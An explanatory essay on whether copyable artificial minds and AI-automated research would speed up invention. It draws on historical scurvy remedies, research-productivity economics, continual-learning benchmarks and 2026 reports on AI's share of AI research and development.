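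Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective supply of computing grows roughly tenfold a year. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending rises about 2.5 times, and better algorithms do about three times as much with the same computing. After ten years of that growth, developers could run roughly ten billion copies of today's systems for each one now running, which is more than the number of people on Earth. This projection assumes that one decade's trends continue through the next, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may use up much of the increase. Emulations would probably be scarcer at first. Sotala points out that an emulation has to reproduce the workings of a brain, while the designers of an AI can use any method that works.

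### What copying does to skill

Each human expert takes decades to produce, and training one doesn't shorten the training of the next. Sotala says it takes two to three decades from birth, depending on the job, before a person can do productive work, and cites a 2010 American estimate that raising a child to 18 costs $216,000 to $252,000. This is a very rough stand-in for the cost of training an expert, because it leaves out university and people have other reasons for raising children. At $250,000 each, a thousand experts would cost $250 million and ten thousand $2.5 billion.

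A developer pays to train a model once, however many copies it runs. Suppose, for illustration, that training a model to do a person's job costs $1 billion. Each copy's share is $1 million if the company runs a thousand copies and $10,000 if it runs a hundred thousand. At 4,000 copies, the share falls to $250,000 and training the model becomes cheaper than training people, not counting people's wages or the model's electricity and chips. The difference in time is even larger. A navy that wants twice as many surgeons has to wait years for them, but a company can double its copies as soon as it has the hardware.

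Patel inferred that developers would give their models much deeper training than any person gets, equivalent to a doctorate in every relevant field, because they could spread the cost over many copies. He also expected companies to copy whole teams known to work well together. AI companies already run many copies of one model, but a copy as skilled as the best human engineer in every part of the job is still conjecture.

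A perfect copy of an expert's mind would preserve his mistakes along with his skills. Such copies would have removed one cause of the navy's later trouble with scurvy. By 1875, when George Nares sailed for the Arctic, no surgeon who had treated the disease in the 1790s was still serving. If the navy had kept an emulation of one, it could have sent him with Nares, and he would have recommended lemon juice. But he might have mistakenly accepted limes as well, because people in his day treated the two fruits as interchangeable.

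A backup helps only if somebody thinks to consult it. For example, the Admiralty's inquiry into scurvy on Nares's Arctic expedition missed evidence in the navy's own files. Experts who never died could also keep defending an old theory long after human experts would have left the field.

Sotala describes another use of backups, which he takes from Carl Shulman. An employer could save an emulated worker in a rested and eager state, run a copy until it tired, then delete it and start again from the saved version. This might suit routine work, but it would work poorly for research, because each new copy would lack whatever the last one had learned.

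Copying does less to spread skill between organisations, and might even slow it. An engineer who changes employer takes her skill with her, but a model's owner can refuse to release its file, even though the file takes little time to copy. Patel noted that a car maker can hire away a rival's engineers and still lack the rival's self-driving model and the driving data used to train it. He expected intellectual property to become a firm's main protection once labour was easy to copy. Organisations may also be unwilling to pay for a skill they could obtain. The shipowners who would not pay for proper citrus juice would probably not have paid to run a copy of a surgeon who recommended it.

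Copying a mind also doesn't create expertise that the original lacks. In 1700 nobody knew why lemon juice cured scurvy, and a million copies of the best physician alive would not have known either until one of them found out.

### Editing, inspection and sharing

A developer can retrain a model and replace every copy with the new version, which might remove a false belief from the whole population at once, whereas a scientist has to persuade colleagues one at a time. Replacing every copy might also weaken lock-in where a design persists because too many people would have to change their habits together.

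Retraining is less precise than this suggests. A neural network stores different pieces of knowledge in the same set of numbers, so training it on something new can damage what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test for AI agents, traces research on this problem back to 1989.

Bostrom expected experiments on emulations to be fairly easy. For example, researchers could add neurons to one region of the cortex and see what changed. Sotala described a larger version, in which a mind makes thousands or even millions of altered copies of itself, tests them over a long period and deletes those that are no better. The copies might well object, and the mind would be working by trial and error, finding improvements without knowing why they work.

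Developers can read every number inside a model, but they still have to work out what the numbers mean. Sotala cites Richard Loosemore's argument that a mind's overall behaviour may not follow from its parts according to any mathematical rule. If so, complete access to the parts would not be enough to understand the mind.

Investigators could use a saved mind to study a mistake. They could restore an AI system to the moment before a decision, change one fact and run it again. Historians cannot do this to find out why the Sick and Hurt Board turned down fruit juice in 1754. Investigators would also need a record of the system's surroundings, and they would have to run the system several times, because the same AI system can give different answers to the same question.

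Identical copies of a mind can share what they learn most easily. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program that synchronise their databases every hour, so that each knows what the others have learned. This requires a common format for memories, which he thought first-generation emulations would lack. Copies of an emulated chemist would therefore start with the same skills but begin to diverge on the first day, and they could share what they learned only through speech and writing.

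AI developers can already share learning between copies in a limited way. During training, identical copies can work on different examples, and the developer averages the changes computed from each example. Genewein and colleagues say that recordings of another agent's actions may not contain enough information about cause and effect to teach a system to make good decisions. Patel expected copies to exchange internal states directly, which remains conjecture.

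### Breadth of knowledge

People can hold only four or five things in working memory, by the estimate Bostrom used, and in a lifetime they can read only a small part of what others have written. Language models have much wider knowledge. Patel gives the example of Llama-7B, a small and now old model, which he says has more knowledge of both particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert.

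Broad knowledge helps most when somebody has already found the answer but the people who need it haven't heard of it. If somebody had given a modern AI system the reports on Nares's expedition and on the earlier Arctic crew that carried lemon juice, and asked a suitable question, it could have connected the two in minutes. It could not have used Joseph Banks's journal before anyone published it. It would also have read many confident arguments for wrong theories. An emulation would start with only what the person it copies knew and would have to read the rest.

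### Where people still have the advantage

Much invention involves skilled manual work. Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich had to keep guinea pigs, feed them and examine them for signs of scurvy. An AI system could plan that experiment, but it would need people or robots to carry it out. An emulation might remember how to handle an animal, but it would still need a body that moved enough like its old one. Genewein and colleagues leave forecasts of robotics out of their report, although they say the means by which AI acts on the world will matter greatly.

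People also bring different experiences to a problem. For example, William Morton's demonstration of ether anesthesia made up for Crawford Long's failure to publish. Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that innovation depends on how freely information moves among many engaged minds. Copying increases the number of minds, but copies that start out identical have less variety than a human population.

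Slow communication may also give humans an advantage. Genewein and colleagues describe Neil Lawrence's argument that because people can take in and give out information only slowly, they have to form compact ideas of the world and of one another. Machines with faster connections might never need such ideas. Models trained on human writing do seem to learn many of them, but it is unclear whether they learn enough.

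### Learning on the job in 2026

Researchers have tested learning from experience more directly than any other human advantage. A surgeon who watches a treatment fail automatically learns a little from it. An emulation should too, since a faithful copy of a brain would include the way it learns. Developers normally fix a language model's parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training, before they release it. After that, an agent built on the model learns mainly from text. It can reread the record of its work so far, or the software around it can save notes and supply them later.

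*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews and scores higher if it makes fewer exploratory searches. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. An agent that remembers these quirks should need fewer searches later. Halfway through, the benchmark renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

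Researchers ran each system with its accumulated experience and again with a fresh start for every problem. They measured normalised gain, which is the improvement from experience as a share of the improvement still possible. If an agent scores 0.2 from a fresh start and 0.4 with experience, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, or 25 per cent. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in view, averaged 25.4 per cent. The maximum is an ideal score that a person might not reach either, so this figure does not mean the system has a quarter of human ability.

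The researchers concluded that showing a model its full history works better than specialised memory software, but their figures only partly support this. With GPT-5.4, the Mem0 memory system gained 20.2 per cent and the full history gained 20.1, a tie given the wide margins of error. Two other memory systems gained less than 9 per cent with the same model. Agents often stuck with an early mistake even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. In a task based on studies of disease, no system found the underlying pattern. Misleading correlations seem to have misdirected them, much as the health of Captain Cook's crews led people to credit malt.

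*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, describes a test of newer models on longer professional assignments. More than 50 experts wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels that build on earlier ones. In one task, an agent reviews the design of an old computer chip, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a repair, checks the chip's security and writes a notice to customers about its faults. An agent must meet every requirement at one level before trying the next. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of all levels and finished 23.3 per cent of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt at each level it failed.

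These figures understate how well the agent did on individual assignments, because every level it never reached counts as a failure. An agent that learned nothing but had a steady three-in-four chance of passing each level it reached would pass about 46 per cent of all levels and finish 24 per cent of the tasks. The result could therefore reflect very little learning, but it could also reflect a good deal, because the later levels are meant to be harder. The exam's developers rank continual learning in five tiers, from agents that store experience by fixed rules to agents that choose their own research problems. They place current products at the first tier, with signs of the second.

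*Learning on the Job* (2026) reports more encouraging results for an agent with fixed parameters that kept an external memory of whether its attempts had succeeded and of corrections it received afterwards. Using the model Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in a fixed set of documents. The memory also led to solutions for 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. An agent can therefore learn usefully after release without retraining, at least when somebody tells it what it got wrong.

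AI agents' notes have an advantage over human experience, because thousands of other agents can read them as soon as one agent has written them, but mistaken notes spread just as quickly. Asawa and colleagues found that stored memories often made performance worse, because agents had generalised from too little evidence or kept trusting facts that had since changed.

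## Would invention still be slow?

Invention can be slow because people think slowly, because problems get harder once the easy ones are solved, or because inventors have to wait for experiments, equipment and materials. Fast, numerous artificial minds would directly remove only the slow thinking. They would face the same problems and would still have to wait for experiments. For example, if an AI system repeated Axel Holst's work on scurvy, its guinea pigs would take as long to develop the disease as his did. How much faster artificial minds would invent depends on how much of the delay comes from each cause. Of the three, economists have studied the growing difficulty of problems most thoroughly.

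### How quickly problems get harder

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research productivity by dividing a technology's yearly growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. They counted "effective" researchers, the number of skilled workers a field's research budget could have hired, because research money also pays for equipment and for people of very different ability. Many theories of economic growth assume that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing by the same percentage every year, which implies that research productivity should stay constant.

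Research productivity fell in almost every case. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort behind that growth rose 18-fold, so by 2014 each effective researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. The published version of the study (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives the same figure. The size of the fall depends on whose research spending is counted. It is eightfold on the narrowest measure for the whole industry and nearly 350-fold on Intel's spending alone, mainly because Intel was tiny in 1971.

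American farmers roughly doubled their yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat between 1960 and 2015. Over four of those decades, research effort on improving corn seed rose 23-fold, while the productivity of that research fell 52-fold. The fall is 12-fold if research on pesticides and herbicides is included. Cotton is an exception, because its research productivity rose by this broader measure.

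For medicine, the economists compared years of life saved with the number of published clinical trials. For cancer, the ratio fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial in 1985 to just over one by 2006. But it had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research in a field can become easier before it becomes harder.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve |
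|---|---|---|---|
| Whole U.S. economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | Rising |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Breast cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | −10.1% | 7 |
| Listed companies, by sales | Three decades | −11.1% | 6 |

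Research effort across the American economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s without any lasting rise in growth. Research productivity has therefore fallen overall, even though inventors have kept opening new fields, as they did in moving from steam to electricity to semiconductors. If new fields had made up for the decline within older ones, overall productivity would have held steady.

These figures show that progress came to require more research, but not why. The reason may be that people take the easiest gains first, as Hanson argued, and that would carry over to any mind. Bloom and colleagues also mention causes that artificial minds might partly escape. The economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors now get their first patent at a later age and work in larger teams, which suggests that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. AI systems would have less of this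 problem, because developers can copy a trained model. Companies may also be doing more research to protect their market position, and they could give that work to AI too. Nobody has divided the decline in research productivity among these causes, so the share that would carry over is unknown.

### When better technology produces more research

Economists often describe the process with this law:

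growth rate of A = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is research effort, and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles growth if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work or talent runs short. The exponent β measures how much harder problems get as technology advances.

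With *S* fixed and β above zero, growth slows as *A* rises. People have avoided this by hiring more researchers. With artificial researchers, better technology could also increase the supply of research. If *S* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate varies as A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up when λ is greater than β. The table shows the results for β = 0.5.

| Research effort | Growth rate after *A* doubles once | After *A* doubles ten times | If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes |
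|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.71 times the original | 0.03 times | 17 months |
| Rises with *A*, λ = 0.75 | 1.19 times | 5.7 times | 10 months |
| Rises with *A*, λ = 0.4 | 0.93 times | 0.5 times | 13 months |

With λ at 0.75, each doubling takes about 16 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over six years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth and note that in natural systems, friction and physical limits usually turn such a curve into an S-shape long before it reaches infinity. With λ at 0.4, research effort rises just as fast as technology, but progress still slows down.

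Handing all research to machines would not be enough to make progress accelerate. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a machine might not, because of diminishing returns and bottlenecks.

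The ratio λ/β determines which row of the table is closest to reality. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production* that when technology and effort both grow steadily, this ratio equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort, so economists can estimate it without knowing λ or β separately. The threshold for acceleration is 1, and the figures from Bloom and colleagues give about 5 for computer chips and 0.3 for the whole economy. The figure for chips gives some support to Yudkowsky's thought experiment about researchers who run on the chips they design, assuming that a chip with twice as many transistors lets them do twice as much research and that factories can keep up.

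The separate estimates are weak. Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 and tested 0.75 as an alternative, because economists disagree about its value and some think it could exceed 1. Erdil and colleagues cite one review of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers, and another that found that problems get only slightly harder as knowledge accumulates.

The main difficulty is deciding what to count as research effort. For example, the chess program Stockfish became far more efficient between 2013 and 2024, with a jump in 2020 when its programmers added a neural network. The count could include only the few people who work on leading chess programs or everyone who studies game-playing software, and either way it leaves out the computers they used for testing. Bloom and colleagues similarly dropped the falling price of light from their study because better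 generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and the economists could not work out how to add up the research.

Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than setting λ to zero, which would mean that effort makes no difference. Few people would believe that, so the data are probably too poor to show the effect. A forecaster certainly can't use them to determine whether λ/β for AI research is 0.9 or 1.1, even though progress would gradually slow at 0.9 and accelerate at 1.1.

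### How much waiting would remain

The growth law does not account for time spent waiting for physical work to finish. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends lasted until it matched the human total. The paper concludes that AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If effort grew 25-fold a year, the law with λ at 1 and the whole-economy β of 3.4 implies that technology would eventually become about 2.6 times better every year, compared with an improvement of about 1.5 per cent a year in the American economy now. Nobody could rebuild factories or run clinical trials fast enough for that. Economists have applied the law to periods in which thinking and laboratory work grew together, so it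 is a poor guide to periods in which only thinking grows.

Yudkowsky made a bold claim about thinking during his debate with Hanson. In a comment on Hanson's post "What Core Argument?", he wrote that fixing the flaws of human minds would speed up the cognitive part of science a thousandfold. That figure is a guess, but even if it is right, science as a whole would speed up much less. Suppose a project takes ten years, with eight years of thinking and two of waiting for experiments and deliveries. A thousandfold speed-up cuts the eight years to about three days, but the two years of waiting remain. The project then goes faster by a factor of:

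1 / (0.2 + 0.8/1,000) ≈ 4.98

This is Amdahl's law again, with thinking in place of the work that copies can share. Once thinking is fast, the project's length depends almost entirely on how much waiting is left, so even thinking a million times faster would make the project only 5 times as fast. If thinking took half the project's time, the same thousandfold speed-up would make the whole project go twice as fast, and if it took 99 per cent, about 91 times as fast.

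A good researcher can also reduce the waiting, as Holst and Theodor Frølich did by experimenting on guinea pigs instead of relying on sea voyages. Artificial minds might find similar shortcuts, simulate part of an experiment, or run tests in parallel that people would have run one after another. The fivefold figure applies only if they carry out the project the way people would. But they might also think of far more ideas worth testing, which would lengthen the queues for equipment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

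AI research involves a lot of waiting for experiments to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used only about 10 per cent of its research computing for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. Better ideas don't immediately increase the number of computers available to test them.

Some improvements also work well only on large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which Hans Gundlach and others found that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the largest scale. In the extreme case, a better method helps only while there is enough computing to use it. Brilliant AI researchers with a fixed stock of computers would then be able to improve their models only for a while.

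### Has AI research sped up?

AI research is the best place to check these arguments because AI systems already do part of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how work changed at the company, which develops the Claude models. Until 2023, its staff wrote code much as people at other technology companies did. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues, citing the same account, report that the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

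Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. AI systems now generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, such as making code run faster, though they still fail most of the complex debugging problems in similar tests. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

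Most of these figures measure how much work AI does, or how well it does particular tasks, not how much faster the models improve. In September 2026 Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. This is compatible with an eightfold rise in code. If writing code took 40 per cent of a project's time, doing it eight times as fast would speed up the whole project by a factor of only about 1.5.

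Newer reports suggest a somewhat faster pace. Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has acknowledged its current pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. This is weaker evidence than a sustained doubling would be.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data in a report quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing used to train models, did not cause the acceleration in progress in late 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. But METR measured progress with Anthropic's own index and used data that outsiders cannot check. The estimate also covers only AI's share of the acceleration, which could itself be small and brief.

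After that report, several forecasters said they expected very powerful AI sooner than they had before. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thought much of this change was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing a similar pace. He also warned against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, since small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly change the timing.

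#### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI's contribution to research is large enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in staff or computing. It requires this product to be greater than 1:

return to research × extra research effort per gain in capability × gain in capability from better methods

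They assumed that the efficiency of AI methods and the resources spent on research both tripled each year, which gives a return to research of 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many tests of AI on one scale. Improving methods adds about 6.5 points each time efficiency rises by a factor of *e* (roughly 2.7). Each extra point would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

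They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

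The estimate could easily be wrong. The engineers' answers were about Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably exaggerated. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4 per cent per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that AI methods become ten times more efficient each year, counting gains at every stage from initial training to final refinement. If that figure replaces the tripling and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing much faster than the calculation assumes, each unit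 of effort yields less progress and the threshold rises.

Two of the paper's nine economists called the calculation "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026) and said they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The paper also reports that newer models seem to help researchers more per point than older ones did. The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, so the latest models may already do better.

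#### A burst that runs out

AI might also speed up only some parts of the research. Suppose running a model involves two processes that each cost $50 in computing, and AI researchers make one of them 100 times cheaper. The total falls from $100 to $50.50, so the model becomes almost twice as efficient. Further improvements to the cheap process would save at most another 50 cents. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of episode a growth spurt. It can look like the start of a lasting acceleration until the unimproved part takes up nearly all the cost.

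*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Several observers had said that agents were contributing to advanced research but taking only the low-hanging fruit.

METR studied one such case, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. Each gain of 1 per cent took a person roughly 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models a version from March 2026 that people had already improved many times, and a budget of up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions. This does not show that they would have done badly at the start of the contest, when easier improvements were still available.

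#### What OpenAI's data show

The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart reproduced by Willison (2026). He guessed that the steepest rise began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending is an input to research, so if it grows while progress continues at the old rate, research productivity has fallen, as it did for chips.

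The futurist Ramez Naam thinks something like this is happening. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, he estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that it would need to be less than twice as strong. Naam argued that OpenAI's figures showed AI automating only short pieces of research, that each gain in ability would speed up research by less than the one before, and that overall AI progress had not yet sped up. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Noahpinion also cites, say that progress has accelerated but find that each further unit of it has cost more.

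Naam's later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examines the length of tasks that AI can complete inside OpenAI, measured by the time a person would need. At an 80 per cent success rate, this length grew much more slowly between June and October than the best-known forecasts had predicted. Those forecasts draw on tests with clear right answers, whereas ordinary research work is messier. Growth may still have been accelerating, even though it was slower than predicted.

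Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because the company had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, while METR's more dramatic findings came from inside Anthropic. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from comparing different companies and different measures of progress. OpenAI's figures are probably the better guide to how much of a researcher's job AI can do. METR's report is more relevant to whether the models are improving faster. It suggests they are, but leaves open whether the acceleration can sustain itself.

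### Mathematics without a laboratory

Mathematicians don't have to wait for test subjects or factories, and AI has advanced unusually fast in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI produced in a single batch. The list also includes less certain results, such as candidate disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers. Noahpinion quotes Dwarkesh Patel recalling that AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. Patel says AI has now solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved questions, in 88 hours.

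In mathematics, an AI system can try an approach, find the error and try again entirely on a computer. Many of OpenAI's manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. If a mathematics project consisted entirely of thinking, Yudkowsky's thousandfold speed-up would apply to all of it. But if one-thousandth of the original project time were spent waiting for a person to read the result, the project would be only about 500 times faster.

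Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, because a persistent system can find many improvements that people have missed. The argument is most convincing for problems with tests that are quick and need little computing, such as making existing code run faster. A new design for a large model may look good on paper or in a small trial and still fail in a full training run, which takes a great deal of computing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to speed up well-defined work sooner than research that is hard to check.

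The recent results in mathematics also don't show that the problems have stopped getting harder. Mathematicians had left many questions unanswered because nobody had the time or patience to pursue them, and AI may be working through the easier ones. If AI starts producing fewer comparable results per dollar of computing, research productivity will be declining in mathematics too, for some reason other than the wait for experiments.

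## Would artificial minds still advance by trial and error?

An AI system working on a proof can try thousands of ideas in a day because a computer checks each one. Most human technology also came from trial and error, but far more slowly, and often nobody knew why the successful versions worked. If people needed trial and error only because they understood too little, better minds might skip much of it. But some facts can be learned only by trying things, and any mind would have to run those trials.

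### Improvement without understanding

Anthropologists use the term cumulative culture for knowledge that builds up over generations until it exceeds what any one person could have invented. It depends on variation, copying and selection. Bow makers, for example, differ in the wood they choose and the shape they carve, partly on purpose and partly by accident. Apprentices copy the bows that shoot best and add small changes, while poor designs disappear. After enough generations, the bows may be excellent even though no maker could explain why their length, thickness and curve work well together.

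Maxime Derex and his colleagues tested whether a design can improve like this while understanding stays the same. They gave French university students a wheel with four spokes and a weight that slid along each spoke. The students had to arrange the weights so that the wheel rolled down a sloping one-metre track as fast as possible. They worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and then passed the last two arrangements, with their results, to the next student in the chain. After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

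The average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour on the first students' final attempts to 145.7 after five generations. The maximum possible was about 154, so the chains had made roughly 70 per cent of the possible improvement. Understanding did not improve; the average score was 4.60 out of 10 at the start and 4.47 at the end. Students with a background in physics or engineering scored no better than the others.

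In 14 more chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but this had no clear effect on the wheels' speed. The speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and on whether they are unbalanced at the start, and most theories covered only one of these factors or neither. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse. They had mostly built wheels that fitted the theory, so they saw little of the other factor's effect. Robert Scott's doctors similarly inspected tins for taint and overlooked the lack of fresh food.

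In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, a researcher not involved in the experiment, says that imperfect understanding is still understanding. The students did not move the weights at random, and they avoided arrangements that were bad in every respect. They also got an exact result from the wheel within about half a minute, which is close to ideal for tinkering, whereas a naval surgeon might wait months to learn whether a remedy for scurvy worked.

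#### Skills lost in Tasmania

Copying can also lose knowledge. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and ate fish, and that they had given up both thousands of years before Europeans arrived. In a 2004 paper, Joseph Henrich attributed the losses to the island's small population. He assumed that everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short, but a few do better by luck, and the next generation copies the best of them. In his model, average skill changes in each generation by:

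−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how much skill a typical learner fails to pick up, β is how widely the learners' results vary, and *N* is the number of people learning from one another. A larger group is likely to have more lucky learners. If α is eight times β, skill declines in any group of fewer than about 1,670 people. If α is nine times β, as it might be for a harder skill, the threshold is about 4,550. A group that shrinks may therefore lose its most difficult skills while keeping the easy ones.

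Critics have disputed both the model and its use for Tasmania. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that Tasmanian tools were adequate for the way people lived there. If so, Tasmanians may have given up some tools without forgetting how to make them. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that models of this kind link population size to technology only under implausible conditions, and that the link does not fit the archaeological evidence or evidence from recent hunter-gatherers. For example, people often learn from their parents rather than from the most skilled craftsman. Tasmania is therefore a doubtful example of a population too small to keep its skills, although the model still shows how such a loss could happen.

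Copying an AI system's file loses none of the skill stored in it, because the copy is exact, so even a single copy would preserve the skill. But if thousands of copies all approached a problem in the same way, their attempts would vary little and the skill would hardly improve. Human apprentices make many useless mistakes and a few that turn out to be improvements. Developers who remove copying errors would have to get variety from somewhere else.

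### What better reasoning could remove

Better reasoning would have prevented some of the mistakes about scurvy. A careful reader of Captain Cook's reports could have seen that the good health of his well-fed crews was weak evidence that malt worked against the disease. But with the chemistry of the time, people could only learn that copper pipes ruin lime juice by running juice through copper and testing it.

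Yudkowsky believes that a well-designed mind would need far less evidence than people do. In a 2008 essay, "That Alien Message", he claimed that an ideal reasoner watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. Information theory gives the claim some support. A yes-or-no observation can at best halve the number of possibilities, so picking one theory out of 100 million takes at least 27 such observations. A camera frame holds far more information than those 27 observations, and human scientists use very little of it.

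However, considering a theory is much easier than establishing it. Newton's theory of gravity also fits a falling apple, and its predictions differ from general relativity's by far too little for a webcam to detect. Astronomers told the two theories apart by measuring Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the sun.

The same arithmetic also sets a minimum for every mind. If a working engine depends on 1,000 yes-or-no facts about its materials, and none of them follows from the others or from known laws, even a perfect reasoner would need at least 1,000 suitable observations. This is the strongest version of Hanson's point that a good tool takes thousands of small insights. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson also listed "lumpy design" among the conditions that let one competitor greatly outdo the rest, and Yudkowsky agreed. A design is lumpy if its quality depends on a few crucial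 choices instead of many small ones. A brilliant mind would have its largest advantage on lumpy problems.

In at least one part of AI research, progress comes mostly in small steps. The 82 improvements that made training 33 times faster in the NanoGPT contest sped it up by an average of only about 4 per cent each.

AI systems start with many of the details that people have already found. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to writing, print and markets, which also let people use what others have learned. On this view, a language model is a new way to transmit cumulative culture, and the people who wrote its training data did the experimenting. That was a fair description of most chatbots, but AI agents now run their own experiments.

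### How good is research by AI agents?

The quality of that research depends heavily on whether the agent can easily tell a good result from a bad one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues studied a case in which it could not. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and further money for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded its work.

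The agents read the literature, repaired faulty computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Their first ideas resembled those of the human authors. But those authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. One reviewer called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal could work.

The agents did plenty of trial and error, but did it badly. They tested good ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them when the first results were poor. In the study of tables, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction in the remaining 110 hours. Suppose a sound idea shows a clear benefit in only 30 per cent of tests that small. A researcher who drops it after one failed test will lose it 70 per cent of the time, while one who runs five independent tests and drops it only if all five fail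 will lose it 17 per cent of the time.

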